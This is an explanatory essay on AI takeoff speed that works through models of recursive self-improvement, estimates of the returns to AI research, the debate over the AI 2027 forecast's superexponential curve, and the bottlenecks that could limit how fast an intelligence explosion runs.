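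### Has recalcitrance been rising or falling?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect explosive growth afterwards. He argues that people in most fields find the easy ideas first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Even a slow decline compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. If each round gains 5% less than the one before, the fiftieth gains 8% as much as the first.

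Thorstad thinks several of Bostrom's reasons for low recalcitrance plausibly explain how AI might improve for a while, but he doubts that they support growth over many orders of magnitude. This criticism seems right, since most of the gains Bostrom lists are one-off.

Thorstad also rejects the 18-month example. Bostrom bases it on software advances and Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors per chip, but admits in an endnote that the chip industry has kept increasing its investment. Thorstad cites an economic review which found that keeping up the same pace of doubling took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. According to *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, he thinks the history of hardware suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

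Whether recalcitrance rose or fell between 1971 and 2014 depends on how intelligence relates to transistors. With a doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three millionfold over that period, while effort grew eighteenfold. If intelligence is proportional to the number of transistors, the yearly gain in intelligence also grew three millionfold, so recalcitrance fell by a factor of about 165,000. If each doubling of transistors instead adds one point of intelligence, the yearly gain stayed at half a point, so recalcitrance rose eighteenfold.

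Thorstad has good reasons to prefer something like the second scale. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. The first scale also implies that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which is hard to believe. But a linear scale can make large practical differences look small. Deep Rybka 3's rating was less than 20% higher than Deep Blue's, yet a player with that lead would win almost every match. For takeoff speed, the relevant scale is how much a system adds to AI research, which neither transistor counts nor chess ratings measure.

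Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict explosive growth, because such growth would be very unusual. Bostrom agrees that a change this large and this fast has no precedent. Thorstad's criticism works best against confident forecasts of growth that keeps accelerating through many orders of magnitude. Ord also finds singular growth harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. The criticism is weaker against forecasts of a shorter burst, since the system in the exponential example becomes ten times as intelligent in under two years even though recalcitrance never falls.

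## Do the returns to AI research decide whether progress runs away?

Bostrom's equation doesn't say how quickly AI gets harder to improve. Economists have an equation for technology in general that makes this something people can try to measure, by comparing how fast research effort grows with how fast technology improves. Charles Jones published it in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive each researcher is. The power λ (lambda) is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate. The power β (beta) is above 0, which makes new ideas harder to find as technology advances.

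Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. Doubling the number of researchers then makes progress only 1.5 times as fast. If the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate halves every time A quadruples, and restoring the earlier rate takes 3.2 times as many researchers. As Ord explains, Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to exponential population growth.

### Replacing the researchers with software

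Once AI systems do the research, the amount of research labour depends on A. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power available. The labour supply is then L = C × A, and putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, this is the familiar dA/dt = kA^p, with a growth exponent of p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is larger than β, or in other words when r = λ/β is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p, so an r of 1.2 in his paper means something different.)

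The ratio r, the return to research, is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the example, A doubled twice, and keeping growth steady took 3.2 times as many researchers, or 1.67 doublings. Dividing 2 by 1.67 gives an r of 1.2, the same as 0.6/0.5. AI software that becomes four times as efficient supplies four times as much labour, which is more than the 3.2 times needed, so progress speeds up. If β were 0.75, r would be 0.8, and keeping growth steady would take 5.7 times as much labour, so progress would slow down.

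In Thorstad's example of computer chips, research effort rose eighteenfold, or about 4 doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 21 times. Dividing the second number of doublings by the first gives an r of about 5, so chips would have passed the test for runaway growth if they had done the research themselves.

### How much difference the exponent makes

Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 0.69 a year, which would double it every year if the rate held.

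| Year | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 | 8 | 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 32 | 368 |
| 6 | 21 | 64 | 7,400 |
| 8 | 42 | 256 | infinite since year 7.2 |

With p = 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 1/(0.2 × 0.69), or about 7.2 years. With p = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, so A keeps growing but never becomes infinite. After one year, A is 1.9, 2 and 2.1 in the three columns, so estimating p from early progress would need very accurate data.

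The infinity comes from assuming that software can always double again. Davidson and Houlden (2025) point out in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that no program will ever make a basic calculator think like a top human expert. But Ord notes that the steep part of the curve might be brief and still cover a very large range of A.

### More researchers or better ones?

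Because A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. If A rises a thousandfold, a company can run a thousand copies of an AI researcher instead of one, but the copies don't have to be any smarter than the original. Ord thinks this makes the model something of a lower bound, since the AI systems would presumably work on making themselves more intelligent as well as more efficient.

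The equation also treats many weak researchers as equivalent to a few brilliant ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this view, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency from capability, which it defines as the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

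Ho and Whitfill similarly suggest in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably change very little. They are unsure how modelling intelligence itself would affect the estimate of r. Greater intelligence might be worth far more to research than more copies, which would raise r. But intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, and using it as the measure of output would lower r.

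### What people have measured

Researchers usually estimate r by counting how many times a type of software doubled in efficiency while the number of people working on it doubled once. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduced a set of these estimates. According to Davidson and Houlden, the best data are for computer vision, where the estimate is about 1.4. The other estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits), 1.6 for programs that solve logic puzzles, and 3.5 for problem solvers. In an earlier 2025 paper, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson relied heavily on these estimates to argue that AI software could plausibly improve itself at an accelerating rate.

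Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI repeated the exercise for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates were all above 1, but the uncertainty was large enough that the full range of estimates included values below 1.

Counting papers is a poor way to measure effort. For example, language models depend on "residual connections", an idea largely inspired by computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method based on OpenAI. Since late 2022 its spending on computing power had grown at about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85, while the efficiency of language models had grown at about 1.1, which means roughly tripling every year. If computing power gets two thirds of the weight, the inputs grew at 1.15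 a year, so r was 1.1/1.15, or just under 1. This method ignores academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

The estimate of r is no more certain than its inputs. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post, suggests that the computing power needed to match an existing model may fall sixtyfold a year rather than threefold. Using the sixtyfold figure in the OpenAI calculation raises r from just under 1 to 3.6. The post's data include some outliers and leave out proprietary models whose training costs are unknown, and catching up with an existing model may be easier than building a better one. Still, with an input that could be this far off, the calculation can't show whether r is above or below 1.

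Past data also come from years when companies were hiring more people and buying more computers. If AI labour grew while the supply of computers stayed fixed, Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction would divide every estimate by three, which would put them all below 1.

Even a perfect measurement of the returns to research might not apply during an explosion in AI progress. Jones designed the equation for whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. With λ at 0.6, the equation implies that a million times as many researchers would make a decade's progress in 22 hours, although many experiments take longer than that to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the return to research outside steady growth as an open problem. Ho and Whitfill want experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing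 what they discover. They admit that only a few companies could afford to test the results at the scale of the largest models.

### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's earlier work asked how long AI would take to reach full automation in the first place. His 2023 report used equations like Jones's to project improvements in chips and algorithms, but *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides about the model, reduces it to a division:

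takeoff time = compute gap ÷ yearly growth of effective compute

Effective compute is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. The gap is how much more effective compute developers need to train AI that can do all economic tasks than to train AI that can do 20% of them. Both are measured in factors of ten, so a gap of 3 means a thousand times as much effective compute.

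| Case | Compute gap | Growth per year | Takeoff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | 0.5 years |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 years |

In the decade before the report, effective compute grew by about one factor of ten a year. Half of that came from higher spending, most of the rest from better algorithms, and a little from cheaper chips. Davidson expected spending to grow more slowly during takeoff, but expected AI to double the rate of progress in chips and algorithms, which gave the median of 1.3.

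The size of the gap is mostly a guess. A small gap would fit the large effect that brain size seems to have on intelligence in people and animals, but a large gap would fit the wide variety of jobs in the economy, some of which suit AI much better than others. Between the aggressive and conservative cases, the gap varies by a factor of eight and the growth rate by a factor of four, so the gap accounts for more of the difference in takeoff time. The model also ignores training data and assumes that companies use each system as soon as they build it.

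The slides offer only a guess about the period after full automation: superintelligence would more likely than not follow within a year. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model covers that period in more detail.

### Simulating what happens after full automation

Davidson and Houlden start from the day an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 AI systems that are just as capable and think 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour. They assume it never gets more computers, so all further progress comes from software. They count an improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many AI systems would.

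The simulation has four inputs, each drawn at random from a range.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to adding parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of labour suddenly doubles. If this input is 0.3, doubling the labour makes progress only 23% faster. (Davidson and Houlden call the input p, but it isn't the growth exponent.)

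The simulation then goes from one doubling of software to the next. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to about 11 days. The next doubling is shorter if r is above 1 and longer if r is below 1. The simulation also lowers r slightly after each doubling, so that r reaches zero and progress stops when software reaches its limits.

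Davidson and Houlden chose an initial speed-up of 8 times, which is lower than most of their evidence suggests. When asked directly, five AI researchers gave answers implying that software progress would be about 10 times as fast. Their answers about separate sources of improvement imply 28 times, and a simple economic model gave 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose the lower figure to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

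Their figure for r also starts from a measurement, but most of it is adjustment.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger hardware arrives for researchers to design new algorithms for | 1.7 |
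| Improvements get harder in the years before full automation | 1.2 |

Each step is reasonable, but together they nearly triple the original figure and then cut the result by more than two thirds, leaving it only 0.2 above the threshold. At the fourth step, Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a quarter to account for fixed computing power, whereas Ho and Whitfill's correction for the same problem would reduce it by two thirds. With that correction and the other steps unchanged, the final figure would be about 0.5.

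### What the simulation found

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that AI makes at least three years' worth of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it makes at least ten years' worth. For the same progress within four months, their estimates are about 40% and 10%. A year's worth means a year of overall AI progress at recent rates, from better software and more computing power combined. It took about three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three to get from ChatGPT to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

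The 60% figure depends more on the initial speed-up than on r. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently supplied half of all AI progress. If software progress stayed eight times as fast for a year, the company would make eight years of software progress, which counts as four years of AI progress. It would therefore pass the three-year mark without accelerating further, as long as progress didn't slow much. With the median inputs, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limits, and by then the pace has risen by about a third at most. Making ten years of progress in one would require either a much larger initial speed-up or an r that stays well above 1 for a long time.

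The limits of software are therefore very important. If r stayed at 1.2 forever, each doubling would take about 3% less time than the last, and the median case would reach infinity in about eleven months.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the limits by comparison with the human brain. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a person's brain does while learning over 30 years, so matching human learning would gain about four factors of ten. They then list ways software could learn better than people. The brain has far more connections than a lifetime of experience can train well, and avoiding that mismatch might bring a gain of 10 to 100,000 times. Better teaching material might bring a gain of 3 to 300 times. Multiplied together, all their high guesses gave 14 factors of ten beyond the brain. They reduced this to 10 factors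 of ten because 14 seemed extreme and some of the gains might overlap.

Critics thought these ranges were too narrow. One asked why better teaching material couldn't be worth a factor of 3,000 or 3 million, since nothing in the paper rules that out. The same critic worried that readers would mistake a detailed simulation for strong evidence. Davidson agreed that he had probably understated the uncertainty about the limits, and that a wider range would make very dramatic outcomes more likely. But he argued that the estimate still had some value. Ten orders of magnitude is a huge gain compared with past improvements in AI software, and he thought r could well fall below 1 along the way. That is a good reason to doubt that growth would continue forever, but it doesn't show where growth would stop.

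Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. In a variation where AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%. They attribute the rise to using more aggressive values there for r and for the distance to the limits.

### When software is not the only loop

Runaway growth is possible even if r for software is below 1, because AI can also help design and build more computers. Suppose λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5. With fixed computing power, r is 0.8, p is 0.9, and progress slows. Now suppose that every doubling of software efficiency also leads to 41% more computing power, so that C grows as the square root of A. The exponent p becomes 1 + (0.4 × 1.5) − 0.5 = 1.1, and progress accelerates, even though software research is no easier.

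Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough probabilities that each loop could keep progress accelerating by itself. They are about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines several feedback loops in one model. Advances in one field of research help the others, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. This makes r for software less decisive than the 2025 model suggests, but a forecast needs estimates of both r and how strongly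 each sector affects the others.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. It finds that when organisations share improvements, AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation's research is. An estimate of r based on one company, like the one for OpenAI, could therefore be below the threshold while r for the whole field is above it.

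## Does the form of the equation create the explosion?

The threshold at r = 1 is so important because of the equation behind it, dA/dt = kA^p. Growth is exponential at p = 1, but at any higher p, even 1.001, it is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord points out that this sharp divide comes from using a power of A, which is convenient but only one of many choices. Other equations give growth that is superexponential but never singular.

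Ord's counterexample is dA/dt = kA log A, which gives doubly exponential growth, in which the number of doublings itself grows exponentially. With a suitable k, a system that starts with a capability of 2 squares its capability every year, reaching 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and, after five years, about 4.3 billion. Its capability nevertheless remains finite at every later date.

Growth is singular if capability can double infinitely many times in a finite total time. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so all of them together take twice as long as the first. Under A log A, doubling times shrink more slowly, to roughly a half, a third and a quarter of the first, and so on, and their total has no limit. If the first doubling takes a year and the rest follow that pattern, ten doublings take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 and a million take 14.4.

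Singular growth can be slower than non-singular growth for a long time. A system with p = 1.2 that starts at the same level and speed as the A log A system reaches a capability of 53 after five years and 22 million after ten, and becomes infinite about five months later. By year ten, the A log A system's capability has 309 digits. Any real limit on capability would stop both systems long before that, so whether an equation is singular is a poor guide to how dangerous the growth would be.

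Ord thinks the A log A form is plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number. Going from a thousand researchers to a million would then double what each contributes. Duplicated work or a shortage of easy ideas could easily change this relationship. Ord notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had already preferred this form because it avoids infinity. Kurzweil is closely associated with the idea of a technological "singularity", but he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

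### Improvement in rounds

Ord's more important objection is that AI improves in steps. A lab trains a model, uses it to help build the next one, and starts again. The time each round takes is the generation time. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also comes in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder about every tenth of a second, which is often enough to treat the growth as continuous, but a round of AI development may take months or years.

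Suppose an AI system improves in six-month rounds, and each round adds the square of its current capability. If it starts at 1, it reaches 2 after one round, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million, and it passes ten trillion after three years. In the continuous equation with the same numbers, capability becomes infinite after six months, when the system that improves in rounds has only doubled.

If the generation time is fixed, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large each gain is. Only a finite number of generations fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if generation times shrink but never fall below some positive minimum.

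Ord's theorem states that improvement in rounds is singular exactly when generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum and capability grows without bound. Halving the generation time every round satisfies the condition on time, but cutting it to a half, then a third, then a quarter of the original, and so on, does not. The roboticist Hans Moravec had found the same threshold for computers that design their successors, where the nth generation has to be slightly more than n times as fast as the first.

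A system that far exceeds one condition for singular growth still isn't singular if it fails the other. Ord describes a system whose nth round takes 1/n as long as the first and multiplies its capability, A, by 2^A. If A starts at 1 and the first round takes a year, A has 620 digits after just over two years, yet its growth is not singular. In another system, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. That growth is singular, but capability takes about a century to reach infinity, and the first million rounds add only 14 points. People would have much more reason to fear the first system.

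The theorem also shows why shrinking doubling times don't prove that growth is singular. In the example with six-month rounds, capability doubles once in the first round and about 22 times in the sixth. The doubling time therefore falls from six months to about eight days, even though every round still takes six months.

### Solomonoff's model with a minimum round

In Ord's simple version of Solomonoff's model, computing speed doubles each round, and each round takes half as long as the one before, so the time per round shrinks towards zero. The first round takes two years, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

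Now suppose every round must take at least a month, perhaps because new hardware takes that long to make. The first five rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as before. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but it and every later round now take a month. The table shows how many times faster the computers are, counting only completed rounds.

| Years since the start | No minimum | One-month minimum | Six-month minimum |
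|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | infinite | 64 | 16 |
| 5 | – | 262,144 | 64 |
| 6 | – | 1.1 billion | 256 |

A one-month minimum for each round removes the infinity but delays a thousandfold gain by only three and a half months. With a six-month minimum, the same gain takes seven years, compared with 20 years at the original pace. The length of the minimum therefore matters much more than whether there is one.

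Solomonoff's own model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), was more elaborate. The cost of computing halves every four years while people do the research. A steady budget buys artificial researchers, and once they join, costs fall at a rate proportional to the size of the whole research community. If the budget could double the community in one year at starting prices, the community becomes infinite after about 4.6 years. This takes about 11 years with a tenth of that budget and about 21.5 years with a hundredth.

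Any budget above zero leads to infinity in this model, so the infinity comes from the form of the equations and can't be used to estimate how much anyone needs to spend. Solomonoff wrote that such infinities usually show that equations have stopped being valid. He questioned the assumption that computing costs would keep falling exponentially, which had so far required radically new technologies such as transistors and integrated circuits. He still thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

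### A takeoff in four phases

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades, and designing a better way to train a model can take months. An AI agent can take only seconds to rewrite the software that connects it to its tools, but that software is only a small part of what makes the agent good at research. If the model itself stays the same, the gains from rewriting the software will probably run out quickly.

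If generation times do have a minimum, takeoff might go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at its usual pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work and shortens each round, so growth is superexponential.
3. Rounds can't get any shorter, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

With a one-month minimum in Solomonoff's model, the fast exponential multiplies computing speed by 4,096 a year. If the ceiling were a million times the starting speed, this phase could last only about 15 months. The ceiling might be well below the limits of physics, for example because neural networks or silicon chips can't do any better, or because there isn't enough training data for some skills. Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels of intelligence.

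The third phase depends on each round bringing the same percentage gain. If each round instead added a fixed amount, growth would eventually become linear. If the percentage gain kept rising, growth would stay superexponential even with rounds of fixed length. A minimum generation time therefore prevents growth from reaching infinity in finite time, but doesn't determine how fast growth will be.

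### Why measurements can't settle the question

Ord warns that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. Whether growth is singular depends on how the speed of improvement changes at every higher level of capability, including levels that no system has reached. A company might measure p = 1.2 this year and find that it drops to 0.8 after the next tenfold gain, or measure 0.8 now and see it rise later.

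Such measurements still have some value. Ord treats a p above 1 as evidence for an explosion and a p below 1 as evidence against, but would also look at how p has been changing and how far generation times can fall. Leading AI companies could be required to report how long their rounds take, especially for the main stages of training. Generation times are easier to interpret than p because a company can count the months between models without deciding how to score intelligence.

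Near the border between two kinds of growth, tiny differences in the inputs lead to completely different outcomes, but measurements of AI progress are rough. The estimates of r discussed earlier have the same problem, since many are close to 1.

None of this makes rapid AI progress safe. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. Ord thinks this alone would create many of the dangers of an explosion. Solomonoff had a similar worry about a research community a hundred times its former size, and asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, rockets, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year.

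### The curve in the AI 2027 forecast

The choice of curve strongly affected one of the best-known forecasts of AI progress. In April 2025, a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. To support the date, they estimated when there would be a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do all the coding that a leading company's best engineers do, but much faster and more cheaply.

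One of their two methods extended a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. They gave about 40% weight to a curve in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

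In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal worked out what this curve implies. All the doublings together take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite. The first thousandfold gain, from 15 minutes to about a month and a half of full-time work, takes 29 months. The next takes only ten more, and the horizon becomes infinite less than six months after that.

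The date when the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon. An AI that could handle only nanosecond tasks would also reach an infinite horizon in 45 months, even if the forecasters required a horizon of a trillion years for superhuman coding. The date depends heavily on the 10% figure. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite in 90 months, and at 15% it would take 30. Yet the original model used exactly 10% in every simulation that included this curve, while a graph that the forecasters shared with the public used 15%.

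These shrinking doubling times are also not caused by AI speeding up AI research. The forecasters added that effect separately to every curve, including the supposedly exponential one, which made that curve superexponential too.

Past data can't show which curve is right. titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and both matched almost equally well. One reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reaches a horizon of only a few months. Six curves, each with some argument for ignoring data that doesn't fit, put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never. titotal endorses none of the six, but they illustrate Ord's warning about local measurements.

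### The forecasters' reply

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the forecasters admitted that they had spent little time comparing different curves, and that a bug had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. Fixing the bug delayed their median date by about nine months. This and other corrections, some suggested by another critic, moved the median of the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

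But the forecasters defended superexponential growth and said they should have given it more weight. One of their arguments is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible at some finite level of computing power and algorithms, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially on the way there. titotal finds an infinite horizon absurd because it seems to require tasks that would take a person forever. The forecasters reply that it only requires the AI to succeed at every task people can do.

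That is a reasonable answer, but it shows only that growth must eventually become superexponential. It doesn't show when this starts or that each doubling takes 10% less time. The forecasters accept that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, though they think an earlier change is more likely.

The forecasters' other argument is that long tasks depend more than short ones on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, and less on specialised knowledge. An AI that learns to manage a one-year project may therefore need few new skills for a two-year project. titotal doubts this, partly because AI learns from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* supports the forecasters on software tasks whose results are easy to check. It argues that horizons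 on these tasks are already growing superexponentially, because an AI can keep finding and correcting its own errors. Many other tasks don't give an AI such a clear signal that it has made a mistake.

The forecasters also answered the nanosecond example by tying the doubling time to the AI's ability and not to the date. If today's horizon were much shorter, they would assume that today's doubling time was longer. With a horizon ten doublings lower, at just under a second, the current doubling time would be about 13 months instead of 4.5, and the horizon would reach infinity in almost 11 years. This assumption makes the curve more sensible, but it adds no evidence for the 10%. One of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, separately estimated how hard each doubling would be, and his estimates suggested that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones.

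### What the later model changed

The AI Futures Project's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) keeps the shrinking doubling times but predicts that the superhuman coder will arrive much later. With Lifland's median settings, the old time-horizon model gave January 2027 with shrinking doubling times and September 2028 with constant ones. The new model gives December 2031.

About two of the five extra years come from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The estimate is smaller partly because the old model left out diminishing returns to software research. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff adds about one year, and counting the computing power needed for experiments adds about another. The remaining year comes from new estimates of various inputs, mostly about time horizons. Most of the delay therefore comes from correcting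 other parts of the model, not from dropping the curve that titotal criticised most.

The new model is also less explosive after AI takes over all AI research. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only AI's judgement about which experiments to run improves. Doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations, and extra computing power can speed up takeoff in the others.

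The shape of the time-horizon curve still has a large effect. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, found that replacing it with a pure exponential delayed the forecast for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, moved the exponential forecast back to 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the new model for being too sensitive to the curve's shape. Changing just one of the new model's 33 adjustable numbers, the one that determines whether doublings get easier, could move the forecast for automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

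## Can slow steps in the real world limit takeoff speed?

A minimum time for each round of improvement is one kind of bottleneck, meaning a slow or scarce input that limits total speed no matter how much the other inputs improve. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and programming and 10 spent waiting for an experiment to finish. If AI does the thinking and programming 10 times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, which is 5.3 times as fast. If AI does them 100 times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days, which is 9.2 times as fast. Even if the thinking and programming took no time, the experiment would still take 10 days, so the project can never be more than 10 times as fast.

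Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a share s of the original time can't be shortened and the rest goes k times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / [s + (1 − s)/k]

The speed-up stays below 1/s, however large k becomes. A slow share of 10% keeps it below 10x, and a slow share of 1% keeps it below 100x.

But the slow steps can be shortened. In the original project, cutting the experiment from ten days to one would save only 9% of the total time. Once everything else goes 100 times as fast, the same cut saves 83%, so researchers have much more reason to look for a shorter experiment. So anyone who expects bottlenecks to keep takeoff slow has to argue that the slow steps will stay slow even when most of the effort goes into shortening them.

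### Which parts of AI research are still slow?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of the company's researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It also lists computing power as a limit. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's AI agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

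EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises newer figures that OpenAI published in November. In October, agents working without any help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, the success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise over time doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone.

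This unevenness limits how much agents can speed up a whole project. Suppose a project is half monitoring and half writing that code, agents take no time, and people redo everything the agents fail at. People would still do 21% of the monitoring and 75% of the coding, or 48% of the original work, so the project would go about twice as fast. If agents became perfect at monitoring but no better at writing the code, the project would go only 2.7 times as fast as it would without agents.

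Judgement about what to work on may be a slower step than either. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement. When asked about certain ideas behind the company's GPT-6 Astra model, they credited people, but they said an agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. These are only impressions from interviews, but they suggest that this step is also getting faster.

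*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses equations in which the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. If that share halves from 10% to 5%, the limit on the overall speedup doubles from 10x to 20x. Takeoff could then keep accelerating even though some task is always holding it back.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a less dramatic possibility, in which AI helps with only some of the algorithms a lab needs to improve. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model. If AI makes one a thousand times as efficient, total efficiency almost doubles and then stops rising. The paper calls this a "growth spurt". Someone who measured progress during the spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

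### Can more researchers make up for too few computers?

AI labs need computers to test ideas as well as researchers to think of them. If AI systems do the research, a lab might soon have a thousand times as much research labour but hardly any more computing power. How much this would help depends on whether the labour can replace some of the computing. Better researchers might design smaller experiments or discard bad ideas without testing them. Or they might produce ideas faster than the lab's computers can test them.

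Economists often describe such cases with a constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γC^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the total research effort, C is the computing power for research, L is labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a fixed supply of computers. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits total research effort. In the table, both inputs have equal weight and computing power stays at 1.

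| Labour | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 1 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 32 | 2.00 |

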